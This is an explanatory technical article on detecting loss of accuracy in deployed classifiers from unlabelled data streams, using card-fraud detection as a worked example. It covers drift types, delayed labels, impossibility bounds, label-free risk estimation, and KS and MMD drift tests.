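# Detecting model degradation from unlabelled data streams when an adversary may be causing the drift

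## What does it mean to detect degradation without labels?

Banks, hospitals and security companies use machine learning models to sort cases that people cannot check one by one, such as card payments, medical records and software files. Developers train these models on past cases with known correct answers, called labels. After a model is deployed, the cases it receives keep changing, so it may become less accurate, which is called model degradation. Operators can detect degradation fairly easily if they get the correct labels soon after the model makes its predictions. Often they don't, and they have to detect it using only the inputs and the model's outputs.

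A fraud model might score 10,000 card payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. On an ordinary day it catches 80 of the frauds, misses 20, and wrongly flags about 50 of the 9,900 honest payments (0.5%). That is about 70 errors a day, an error rate of 0.7%.

### Streams, risk and three kinds of change

The payments form a data stream: inputs arrive one after another without end, so a detector must decide as it goes. Write X for an input (the amount, the shop, the hour, the device), Y for its correct label (fraud or honest) and f for the model, a fixed function that turns X into a prediction. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk at time t is the expected loss on the data arriving at that time:

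Rₜ = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the simplest loss, the risk is the error rate. A model has degraded when its risk exceeds its level at deployment, R₀, by more than a tolerance the operator sets in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the average risk since deployment. Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad day, but if the model collapses late, the good months before the collapse keep the average risk down.

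Since f stays fixed, its risk can change only if the data do. Two distributions describe the data. P(X) gives the frequency of each kind of input, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label once the input is known. Together they determine the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and concept drift is any change in that joint distribution over time. It comes in three main kinds:

- Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. In December people make larger payments, but a payment of any given kind is as likely to be fraudulent as it was in November.
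- Label shift changes P(Y), the share of each class, while the inputs within each class look as they did. Thieves steal a batch of card numbers and the share of fraud doubles, with the same sort of fraud as before.
- Real drift changes P(Y|X). Fraudsters start to imitate grocery shopping, and a pattern that used to be almost always honest no longer is.

Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found many names in use for the same change and the same name in use for different changes. Security researchers tend to call every kind of change concept drift because, as Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) point out in *ADAPT*, a finite sample rarely lets anyone separate the effects. The kinds also overlap. If the share of fraud goes from 1% to 2% and frauds look the same as before, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of fraud slightly more than double for every payment,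 so P(Y|X) changes too. Label shift is distinct because the new class shares account for all of the change in P(Y|X).

### Has the data changed, or has the model got worse?

People who monitor models often conflate whether the data have changed with whether the model has got worse. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, prove that a stream is free of drift exactly when the data are statistically independent of their time of arrival. That condition does not involve the model f, but the risk depends on f, because the data may shift towards inputs that the model handles well or badly.

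Monitors that track different quantities can give very different results. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) used radio simulations to compare three monitors on models that estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal. Each monitor was set to alarm in 5% of time windows on one familiar channel. The first tracked changes in the inputs, and the second tracked changes in the model's internal activations. The third estimated the model's error directly, by hiding some of the known reference signals in each transmission and checking how well the model reconstructed them. The study counted a window as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times its usual level, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times.

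| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |

An alarm from the input monitor was only slightly more likely when the model was failing than when it was fine. The monitor flagged 43% of the windows on one type of channel where the model did better than usual, but only 13% on another where the error rose severely. It often detected real changes in the data, but it was a poor guide to whether those changes harmed the model's performance. The error monitor's good result does not carry over to fraud, however, because a radio receiver can compare the reference signals it receives with their known values, and a bank has no equivalent.

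The model can also get worse while the inputs look the same. Suppose a group of customers moves to another bank, and fraudsters begin to make payments of the same amounts, at the same shops and hours, as those customers did. P(X) has not changed, and the model still passes these payments, which is now a mistake. Neither the inputs nor the outputs show any sign of this, which is the extreme case of a limit that applies to every detector without labels.

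A change in the input data can be visible while its effect on the model's performance remains unclear. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a failed database join may have written zeros for active users, who are no more likely to leave than before. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false ones) by reweighting old labelled data to match the new inputs. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed would have given a smaller error of 0.09.

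Many engineers monitor input drift as a stand-in for performance, mostly because measuring performance directly requires labels. Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between input drift and performance as weak.

### Detection when labels are at hand

When labels arrive promptly, the operator can track the error rate and raise an alarm when it climbs. The best-known rule is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Bayram and colleagues describe along with the many methods derived from it. After each label, DDM updates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of labels received. It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. DDM issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus two times the stored s, and declares drift at three times.

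Suppose the fraudsters adapt and the model now catches only 20 of the 100 daily frauds. Errors rise from about 70 a day to about 130, an error rate of 1.3%. If DDM has run for one ordinary day, its alarm level is about 0.94%. Assuming average error counts, it reaches that level about 4,000 payments after the change, in less than half a day. If it has run for a month, detection takes about 16,000 payments, because DDM averages the new results with 300,000 older ones. Later methods address this by discarding old results. ADWIN, for example, keeps a window of recent results, splits it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift when the two error rates differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

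Either way the alarm comes within a day or two, provided that each label arrives with its payment.

### Why the labels come late or never

Fraud labels depend on an investigator or a cardholder noticing the fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the time from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of the card in a working detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, and most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer delays at the payments company Ant International, based on chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) and fraud reports from banks. Of the fraud labels received by late October for payments made in April and May 2026, 65.5% had arrived within 30 days, 93.9% within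 90 and 99% within 135. The two studies time different events, which probably explains much of the gap, and neither can include frauds that nobody reports.

On Ant's timetable, a month after the first bad day, the operator of the example model would know of 52 of that day's 80 missed frauds. About five would still be unreported after three months. The early error counts are also misleading. Suppose investigators check every flagged payment immediately, and the operator counts every unreported payment as honest. The operator would then count about 50 errors at the end of the day, whether the model missed 20 frauds or 80.

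Some labels never arrive, and the model's decisions influence which ones. If a bank blocks a payment, no chargeback can follow to show whether the block was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this case from ordinary delay. An error rate computed from verified cases is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model or the label, but it is biased if the model's decisions determine which cases are verified. Waiting for more labels does not remove that bias. DDM and ADWIN have the same problem because they use only verified cases.

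In malware detection, labels are delayed because suspicious files queue for analysis. Security companies run them in sandboxes (isolated machines for observing a program's behaviour) or pass them to human analysts, but both can handle far fewer files than arrive each day. In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes tested how this delay affects error tracking. They arranged a collection of Android apps by date into 250 periods of 500 apps, retrained a classifier whenever DDM signalled drift, and added up how long each missed piece of malware stayed undetected. With immediate labels, drift detection cut this exposure by about half. Each further ten periods of delay increased the exposure by about 7%. Once the delay passed 81 periods, about a third of the stream, the system did no better than one with no drift detector. EDDM, a variant designed to react earlier, reached that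 point at 61 periods. The exact thresholds should be treated with caution, because Botacin and Gomes used one dataset and assumed that retraining takes no time.

Lenders and doctors can wait even longer for labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a lag of 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the loan has to run its course. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the lag for clinical models at months or years. A model that predicts whether a tumour will return within five years cannot be fully scored on this year's patients for five years.

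### How to judge a detector without labels

An unsupervised detector is a rule for raising an alarm using only a model's inputs and outputs. It usually compares them with reference data collected when the model was known to work. Three quantities describe its performance. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the model has not degraded, and power is the probability of an alarm when it has. Detection delay is the number of items between the start of degradation and the alarm.

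All three measures are defined in terms of degradation, so they are stricter than those for a pure change detector. An input monitor that raises an alarm during the December shopping season has correctly detected a change in P(X), but the alarm is still false if the model has not degraded. The period over which false alarms are counted also matters. A 5% false alarm rate per daily test means a false alarm every 20 days on average, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, however long the stream runs.

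Improving one quantity tends to worsen another. When Darabi and colleagues replaced their standard alarm threshold with a more cautious one, the number of test settings that met the false alarm target rose from 113 to 128 out of 135. In the run where they measured the effect on detection delay, the typical delay grew by about a fifth.

### What an adversary may want

The drift discussed so far could have been accidental. In fraud and malware detection, someone profits when the model fails. Drift is adversarial when such a person causes it by adapting the data to the deployed model. The obvious aim is to get past the model, and malware authors disguise their programs to do this. Alam and colleagues count these disguises among the causes of real drift.

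Adversarial drift differs from accidental drift mainly in that an adversary can respond to the defence. An adversary who expects monitoring may try to evade the detector. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, fraudsters change their strategies while preserving the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so monitoring inputs for drift reveals little. The adversary may instead try to provoke false alarms so that the operator retrains a sound model or stops paying attention. One way to pursue either aim is poisoning, which means inserting data into the stream so that a model or detector learns the wrong thing. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) treats the effect of poisoning on drift detectors as a distinct problem.

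### The metric decides what counts as degradation

The fraudsters in the example had the first aim, and they succeeded. How bad the result looks depends on the figure the operator watches.

| Daily figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total error rate | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Frauds missed, of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Honest payments wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | 50 | 50 |
| Payments flagged in all | 130 | 70 |
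| Share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | 62% | 29% |

An operator who tolerates a rise of one percentage point in total error would report no degradation here, even though missed fraud has quadrupled and a model that flagged nothing would have a lower error rate, 1.0%. Total error also doesn't distinguish missed fraud from false alarms. It would be the same 1.3% if the model still caught 80 frauds but wrongly flagged 110 honest payments instead of 50, which would annoy customers but let no extra fraud through.

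Honest payments dominate the total because there are 99 of them for every fraud, but the adversary works on the frauds. Alam and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in Android malware, where their classifiers' average confidence over time is consistently lower on malware than on benign apps. The natural remedy is to monitor the small class separately, which need not make a change harder to distinguish from chance. In the example, the fall in the share of frauds caught is about 15 times its normal day-to-day sampling variation, while the rise in total error is about seven times its own.

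Bayram and colleagues describe a version of DDM that tracks only the share of rare-class cases the model catches. This version raises many false alarms when the common class drifts. A successor, Linear Four Rates, tracks the rates of correct and incorrect predictions for both classes. An operator who knows what each type of error costs can instead include those costs in the loss function. If a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a wrongly flagged payment, the risk in the example nearly quadruples, enough to exceed a tolerance that the change in total error stayed within.

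A monitor can accurately estimate a metric that doesn't reflect how well the system performs its task. Darabi and colleagues used their error monitor to switch between the learned model and a conventional method, choosing whichever had the lower estimated squared error. In a test with changing channels, this reduced the squared error, but the receiver failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% with the conventional method alone, because the learned model's errors lay in the direction that harms decoding most.

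Without labels, the operator of the fraud model can observe only one row of the table directly, the number of flagged payments, which falls from 130 to 70. The same fall would occur if the model worked as well as ever and the number of frauds dropped from 100 a day to about 25. The total error rate would then improve to about 0.55%. The operator cannot tell from the number of flags alone whether fraud has become rarer or fraudsters are evading the model.

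## When can unlabelled data reveal a loss of accuracy at all?

A detector that examined each payment in full, instead of counting flags, would have more information and might pick up new shops, odd hours or unusual amounts. But it could still only detect evasion that changes the payments the bank receives, and fraudsters can sometimes evade the model without changing them.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

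Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 daily payments are small evening purchases at supermarkets, which the model always passes. In a healthy world, all 1,000 are honest. The degraded world is the same except that 60 of them are exact imitations by fraudsters, replacing the purchases of customers who have left.

| Kind of payment | Number a day | Model's decision | Frauds, healthy world | Frauds, degraded world |
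|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening supermarket | 1,000 | Pass | 0 | 60 |
| Other passed payments | 8,870 | Pass | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged payments | 130 | Flag | 80 | 80 |

The model's error rate is 0.7% in the healthy world and 1.3% in the degraded one. In both worlds, the operator receives the same number of each kind of payment, and the model flags 130 payments.

No detector without labels can distinguish these worlds. Let A be the set of records of inputs and outputs that trigger an alarm, so the probability of an alarm is the probability that the record falls in A. If records have the same distribution in both worlds, this probability is the same in both. It is the false alarm rate in the healthy world and the power in the degraded world, so the two are equal. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate therefore catches this degradation 5% of the time, the same as raising alarms at random at that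 rate.

Signals such as the model's confidence, its internal activations or a second model's predictions don't help, because they all depend only on the same inputs. Waiting doesn't help either if the whole sequence of payments has the same distribution in both worlds.

### A limit on every detector

Usually the inputs differ at least a little. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Write P₀ for the distribution of the detector's whole record in the healthy world and P₁ for its distribution in the degraded world. Since "the record falls in A" is one such event,

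power − false alarm rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

The previous example is the case where the distance is zero. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the power and the probability of raising no alarm in the healthy world. The best possible balanced accuracy is ½(1 + TV). The limit also applies to detectors that accumulate evidence over many days, provided that TV is the distance between the distributions of the whole sequence.

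Now suppose the fraudsters' imitation is imperfect. Evening supermarket payments make up 10.6% of the stream instead of 10%, the extra ones are fraudulent, and the mix of all other payments stays the same. The total variation distance for a single payment is 0.006, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate has at most 5.6% power. Over a day of 10,000 independent payments, the number of evening supermarket payments averages 1,060 instead of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 30. The distance grows to about 0.68, which limits power to 73%. The best test, which counts evening supermarket payments, reaches about 64%. After a week the distance exceeds 0.99, and the operator can be almost certain that something has changed.

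An alarm does not show what has changed. Suppose that in a third world a new supermarket opens and evening supermarket payments rise to the same 10.6%, but all of them are honest. The test that raises an alarm on 64% of the degraded days also raises one on 64% of these harmless days. The bound applies to every pair of a healthy world and a degraded one, so a detector is useful only if the degraded world looks different from every healthy world the operator expects to meet, not just from the reference period.

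### Corrupted images and changed labels

Sanderink illustrated the limit with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier correctly labelled 93.88% of the 10,000 ordinary test images. A second model estimated the classifier's error on each image, and Sanderink scored each batch by averaging these estimates.

The first part used 95 batches, each containing all the test images with one of 19 kinds of corruption applied at one of five strengths. Sanderink called a batch broken if the classifier's loss on it was more than twice the loss on clean images, and 78 batches were broken. The score separated broken batches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen broken batch scores higher than a randomly chosen unbroken one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

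In the second part, Sanderink kept the images the same and randomly permuted their labels 95 times. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, but the score was identical every time, and its AUROC was exactly 0.500. Seven other label-free measures, including average confidence and the disagreement between two models, had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for finding the corrupted batches with low accuracy. Their AUROC also fell to 0.500 when only the labels changed.

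Sanderink notes that the second result is guaranteed, because the second model never receives the labels. The result illustrates the theorem but isn't independent evidence for it. The high scores in the first part come from an easy case, where corruption both alters the pixels and reduces accuracy, and stronger corruption increases both effects.

Sanderink mainly studied a model that ranks about 100 US stocks. Over 1,865 trading days, the daily average of a similar score had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for identifying days when the model ranked stocks badly. This may reflect the same limit, but a monitor built from the model's past realised performance reached only 0.51 on the same task, so single days may be too noisy to classify.

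### When the new inputs are unfamiliar

A large change in the inputs is easy to notice, but reference data show only how the model performs on the kinds of input they contain. They provide no information about the correct labels for other kinds.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, make this precise for a learner that has labelled old data and unlabelled new data and must predict the new labels. In their simplest example, the inputs are points on a line between 0 and 1. The old points lie at odd multiples of a small number ξ and all have label 0. The new points lie at even multiples. One possible rule labels every new point 0, and another labels every new point 1. Both rules agree with all the old data. Under either rule, the change from old to new data counts as covariate shift, because no point occurs in both sets and so none has changed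 its label.

Whatever the learner predicts for the new points, its error rates under the two rules add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. Ben-David and colleagues use this argument to prove that, however much labelled old data and unlabelled new data the learner has, some labelling rule gives it an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

Their theorem is about learning a predictor, but the example also applies to monitoring a fixed model. A model that always predicts 0 has an error rate of 0 under one rule and 1 under the other, so any estimate made without labels is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. The old and new inputs share no points, so their total variation distance is 1, and a detector could identify the change with certainty without showing whether the model's accuracy had fallen.

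Ben-David and colleagues argue that it is not enough to require that every new kind of input has some chance of occurring in the old data. The missing points could each have a tiny probability there, and the examples would still work. When the space of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same point will rarely occur in both the old and new samples.

An earlier bound, which they quote, shows what would be enough. For any model h from a chosen class H of models,

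|error of h on new data − error of h on old data| ≤ λ + d.

Here d measures how much the old and new inputs differ in how often they fall in regions where two models in H can disagree. The other term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in H achieves on the old and new data. An operator can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ usually requires at least some new labels, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). In the odd and even example, d is ξ and λ is 1 − ξ. A monitor that tracked d would show almost no change even if the model's error had gone from 0 to nearly 1.

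A large d is inconclusive too, because the bound is only an upper limit on the change in error. A high value permits a large loss of accuracy without implying one. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a guarantee requires both small λ and small d, and that assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a recent response in which the learner must either produce a predictor with low risk or reject the new sample.

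### Accuracy estimation needs an assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers an operator who knows perfectly both the joint distribution of old inputs and labels and the distribution of new inputs, which is more than any real operator knows. A classifier's accuracy on the new data is identifiable if only one value fits what the operator knows. The paper proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, this holds if and only if the operator's assumptions leave only one possible P(Y|X) for the new data.

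P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine the error of any model. Conversely, suppose two versions of P(Y|X) remain possible and differ on some inputs. Take a classifier that predicts 0 where label 1 is more likely under the first version than under the second, and predicts 1 where it is less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first version, but the operator has the same information in both cases. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor for the new data.

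The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, so a particular classifier could be an exception. If two possible labelling rules happen to give it the same error, the operator could know its accuracy without knowing which rule is correct. The theorem also doesn't imply that estimates are poor in practice. Garg and colleagues propose a method based on the model's confidence, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. They add that it must fail on some kinds of shift, because every method does.

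An operator who wants a justified estimate therefore has to assume something about how the labels behave. Three assumptions are well studied.

### Covariate shift with overlapping support

The first assumption is covariate shift, with the added condition that every kind of new input also occurs in the reference data. The operator can then reweight the old labelled cases so that their inputs match the new ones. Write pₛ for the reference distribution and pₜ for the new one. The risk on the new data is

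Rₜ = E[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x),

where the expectation is over the reference data. This is importance weighting. It works because the ratio of the joint probabilities, pₜ(x, y)/pₛ(x, y), reduces to w(x) when P(Y|X) is the same in both.

Suppose foreign online purchases were 2% of the old payments, and the model was wrong on 5% of them and 0.61% of all others, which gives the usual overall error rate of 0.7%. Foreign online purchases now make up 10% of payments. The operator therefore gives each old foreign purchase a weight of 5 and every other old payment a weight of about 0.92. This raises the estimated error rate to about 1.05%, so the operator has found degradation without new labels.

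The estimate is less precise than an ordinary error rate. It depends heavily on the 200 foreign payments among the 10,000 labelled reference payments, and the model gets about 10 of those 200 wrong. Five more errors among them by chance would raise the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point. If the new inputs include a kind that the reference data lack, the weight is undefined and the formula can't estimate the error rate for that part of the stream.

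When the labelling rule changes, the formula can fail completely. Ben-David and colleagues compare two cases in which the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs are identical. In one, the old labelling rule still holds, and retraining on reweighted data cuts the error from 1 to almost 0. In the other, the labels of the new inputs have flipped, and the same procedure raises the error from 0 to almost 1. A monitor based on importance weighting would estimate the old model's error as 1 in both cases, although it is 0 in the second.

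### Label shift with a known confusion matrix

The second assumption is label shift. Since the inputs within each class look as they did, the model's confusion matrix C stays the same. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability that the model predicts class i when the correct class is j, and the operator measures it on labelled reference data. Write μ for the shares of each prediction in the new data and π for the unknown class shares. These satisfy

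μ = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹μ,

provided that C has an inverse. The new error rate is the sum over classes of πⱼ(1 − Cⱼⱼ). The method needs only the model's outputs, so it avoids comparing complicated inputs.

With two classes, the share of fraud is

π = (flag rate − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate).

With the example model's catch rate of 80% and false flag rate of 0.505%, 70 flags in 10,000 payments give a fraud share of about 0.25%, which matches the 25 frauds a day mentioned earlier. When fraud is rare, this estimate is sensitive to the false flag rate. If that rate were actually 0.6%, the same 70 flags would imply only about 13 frauds.

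Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both covariate shift and label shift. In their example, there are two classes, and the inputs of each follow a bell curve. The new data contains the same two curves in different proportions. Either the class proportions have changed (label shift), or the distribution of inputs has changed while P(Y|X) stayed fixed (covariate shift). Both explanations fit the inputs perfectly, but every classifier has a different error rate under each.

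The fall from 130 flags to 70 in the fraud example roughly illustrates this. For simplicity, the table covers only the case where the operator knows nothing about a payment except whether it was flagged.

| What the operator assumes | Frauds a day | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged payments are as likely to be fraudulent as before, and so are passed ones (covariate shift) | 63 | 0.47% |
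| The model catches the same share of frauds as before (label shift) | 25 | 0.55% |
| Fraudsters are evading the model, and there are still 100 frauds | 100 | 1.30% |

Both standard corrections report that the model has improved. If the fraudsters are evading it, the error rate has nearly doubled.

### Three independent views

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that each input splits into three parts, called views, that are statistically independent once the correct label is known. They also assume that the loss splits into one term for each view, plus a term that doesn't depend on the label. These assumptions don't link the old data to the new.

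A simplified case shows why agreement between views can reveal accuracy. Take three classifiers, one for each view, that sort items into two classes and are equally accurate on both. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of classifier i and let sᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, so that s is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Let cᵢⱼ be twice the rate at which classifiers i and j agree, minus 1. Independence implies that cᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ, and therefore

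s₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed from unlabelled data. Suppose the first classifier agrees with the second on 74% of items and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. Then s₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier is 90% accurate. If its agreement with the second and third later falls to 62% and 58%, while those two still agree with each other on 62%, the first classifier's accuracy has dropped to 70%. The calculation is valid even if both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed.

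Two views would not be enough, because they give only the product s₁s₂. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. To handle more classes and other losses, Steinhardt and Liang express the averages, pairwise products and triple products of the views' outputs in terms of the unknown class shares and error patterns, and solve the resulting equations together. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on the size of the model. It grows when one class is rare, as fraud is, and when the views carry little information about the label.

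Even three views leave one ambiguity, because classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. In Steinhardt and Liang's example, a model distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, and someone then swaps the definitions of the two digits. Unlabelled data cannot reveal the swap, so their method reports the lowest risk consistent with the data, which is correct only if the classes still mean roughly what they did before.

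For card payments, the views might be the device, the shop and the cardholder's spending pattern. Their independence is doubtful, because a group of fraudsters may choose all three together. Steinhardt and Liang allow for some dependence by dividing each class into finer hidden types, within which the views must be independent.

### Which assumptions can an operator check without labels?

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute these assumptions, but they can't confirm any of them.

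For covariate shift, the operator can roughly check the overlap by looking for new inputs unlike anything in the reference data. The operator cannot use the inputs to check the other half of the assumption, that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. The two supermarket worlds have identical inputs, but P(Y|X) has changed in only one of them.

Label shift is easier to refute because it requires the new inputs to be a mixture of the old classes in some proportion. A new kind of payment that resembles neither old fraud nor old honest payments would refute it, and so would a flag count that is too low. If every payment were honest, the model would still flag about 50 out of 10,000, so a steady 40 a day would imply a negative number of frauds. Passing this test proves little, because the bell curves in Garg and colleagues' example pass it perfectly whether or not label shift is the true explanation.

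With two classes and three views, the equations use up all the information in the classifiers' agreements, which leaves little to check. With a fourth view, the operator could test whether c₁₂c₃₄ equals c₁₃c₂₄, as it should in the simplified case. But the calculation finds whatever hidden division of the data makes the views independent, and that might be the division between business and private customers rather than the one between fraud and honest payments.

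### Why loss and drift can move separately

If labels arrive and show that the error rate has risen, the operator knows that the model has degraded but not whether P(Y|X) has changed. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that no universal drift detector exists for the supervised case, where detectors usually monitor the model's loss. It also finds that the correlation between loss and drift that these detectors rely on does not hold in general. Universal detectors do exist for changes in the distribution of the observed data.

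In the foreign purchases example above, loss rises even though the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. The model makes more errors because difficult payments have become more common, and retraining may not help if no model can do better on them.

Loss can also stay level while the rule changes. Suppose a bank has two equally common kinds of suspicious payment, and its model passes the first kind and flags the second. At first 20% of the first kind and 60% of the second are fraudulent, so the model is wrong on 20% and 40% of them, or 30% overall. Later those shares rise to 60% and 100%. The model is now wrong on 60% of the first kind and none of the second, which is still 30% overall. Its risk has not risen, so it has not degraded, although a model that flagged both kinds would now be wrong on only 20%.

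Whether drift calls for a new model also depends on the type of model. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) study when no single model can be close to the best in two different periods. For very flexible models that predict probabilities and are scored by squared error, this happens exactly when P(Y|X) has changed. For linear regression, covariate shift alone can cause it, because the best straight line through a fixed curve depends on which part of the curve the inputs come from.

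## What can be learned by comparing new inputs with old ones?

Most detectors without labels compare a sample of new inputs with a sample of old ones. Hinder and colleagues break such detectors down into a few common stages. For the example bank, the procedure might be:

1. Reference window: store payments from a period when the model worked well, such as the first week of November.
2. Current window: store the most recent payments, such as those of the past week.
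3. Test statistic: reduce the difference between the two windows to a single number.
4. Threshold: raise an alarm if that number is larger than chance alone would usually produce.
5. Update: add the newest payment to the current window, drop the oldest, and either keep the reference window, extend it or move it forward. After an alarm, many detectors empty both windows and start again.

Detectors differ mainly in the statistic they compute and in how they choose the windows.

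### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of one numerical feature, such as the amount of a payment. Let F_old(x) be the share of payments in the reference window that are below x, and F_new(x) the same share in the current window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If 40% of the old payments and 55% of the new ones are below 20 dollars, D is at least 0.15. With n items in each window and no change in the data, D exceeds

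1.36 × √(2/n)

about 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the data, provided that n is large and the feature is continuous. For windows of 10,000 payments, the threshold is 0.019.

Suppose a change affects only 1% of the stream. Then F_new is 99% F_old and 1% G, where G describes the changed payments. The true gap is 0.01 × |G(x) − F_old(x)|, which is at most 0.01. The threshold falls to 0.01 only when n reaches 2 × (1.36/0.01)², or about 37,000. The bank would need almost four days of payments in each window before the true gap could reach the threshold, and sampling noise could still hide it.

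The gap is that large only if the changed payments all lie at one end of the feature's range. If they cluster around the median amount, the gap is 0.005 and each window needs about 148,000 payments. In the fraud example, 60 more frauds a day evade the model, which is 0.6% of the stream. The test would need at least about 103,000 payments in each window. Filling the current window with new data would take about ten days, and the model would miss about 600 extra frauds in that time.

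The earlier test that counted evening supermarket payments caught a shift of the same size on 64% of single days. It had two advantages over the KS test. It counted the right kind of payment instead of searching the whole range of a feature, and it used the exact normal rate instead of estimating the normal distribution from a sample. A longer reference window reduces the error in that estimate. With n items in the current window and m in the reference window, the threshold is 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), so a month of reference data (300,000 payments) cuts the current window needed to detect a 1% change from 37,000 payments to about 20,000.

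Most models use many features, and testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With 30 independent features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, at least one test gives a false alarm 79% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of features. For 30 features, this raises the multiplier from 1.36 to 1.88 and the number of payments from 37,000 to about 71,000.

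Testing features separately also misses any change in how they vary together. Suppose half of all payments are small and occur by day, and the other half are large and occur at night. Later, the small payments occur at night and the large ones by day. Every payment now has a combination of size and time that never occurred before, but the distributions of amounts and hours haven't changed, so D should be zero for both features, apart from noise. Hinder and colleagues simulated changes of this sort on two artificial datasets, with 500 runs for each setting, and the feature-wise KS detector performed close to chance on both.

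### All features together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs, using a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is

MMD² = (average k between two old inputs) + (average k between two new inputs) − 2 × (average k between an old input and a new one).

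If the windows come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is about zero.

In the example of small and large payments, suppose that two payments have a similarity of 1, halved for each feature on which they differ. Two payments from the same window match on both features half the time and differ on both half the time, so their average similarity is ½(1 + 0.25) = 0.625. An old payment and a new one always differ on exactly one feature, so their similarity is 0.5. The squared MMD is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25, which reveals the change that the KS test missed.

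A permutation test sets the threshold. The detector pools the two windows, splits the items at random into two new groups and recomputes the MMD. It repeats the random split many times and raises an alarm if the original MMD is larger than, say, 95% of the recomputed values.

With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with unlimited data it would detect any change. With limited data, it struggles with small changes, as the KS test does. A change confined to 1% of the stream produces one hundredth of the MMD it would if it affected every item, and sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the window size. Hinder and colleagues found that every detector they tested got worse as they added features that did not change, and that the KS detector deteriorated especially fast.

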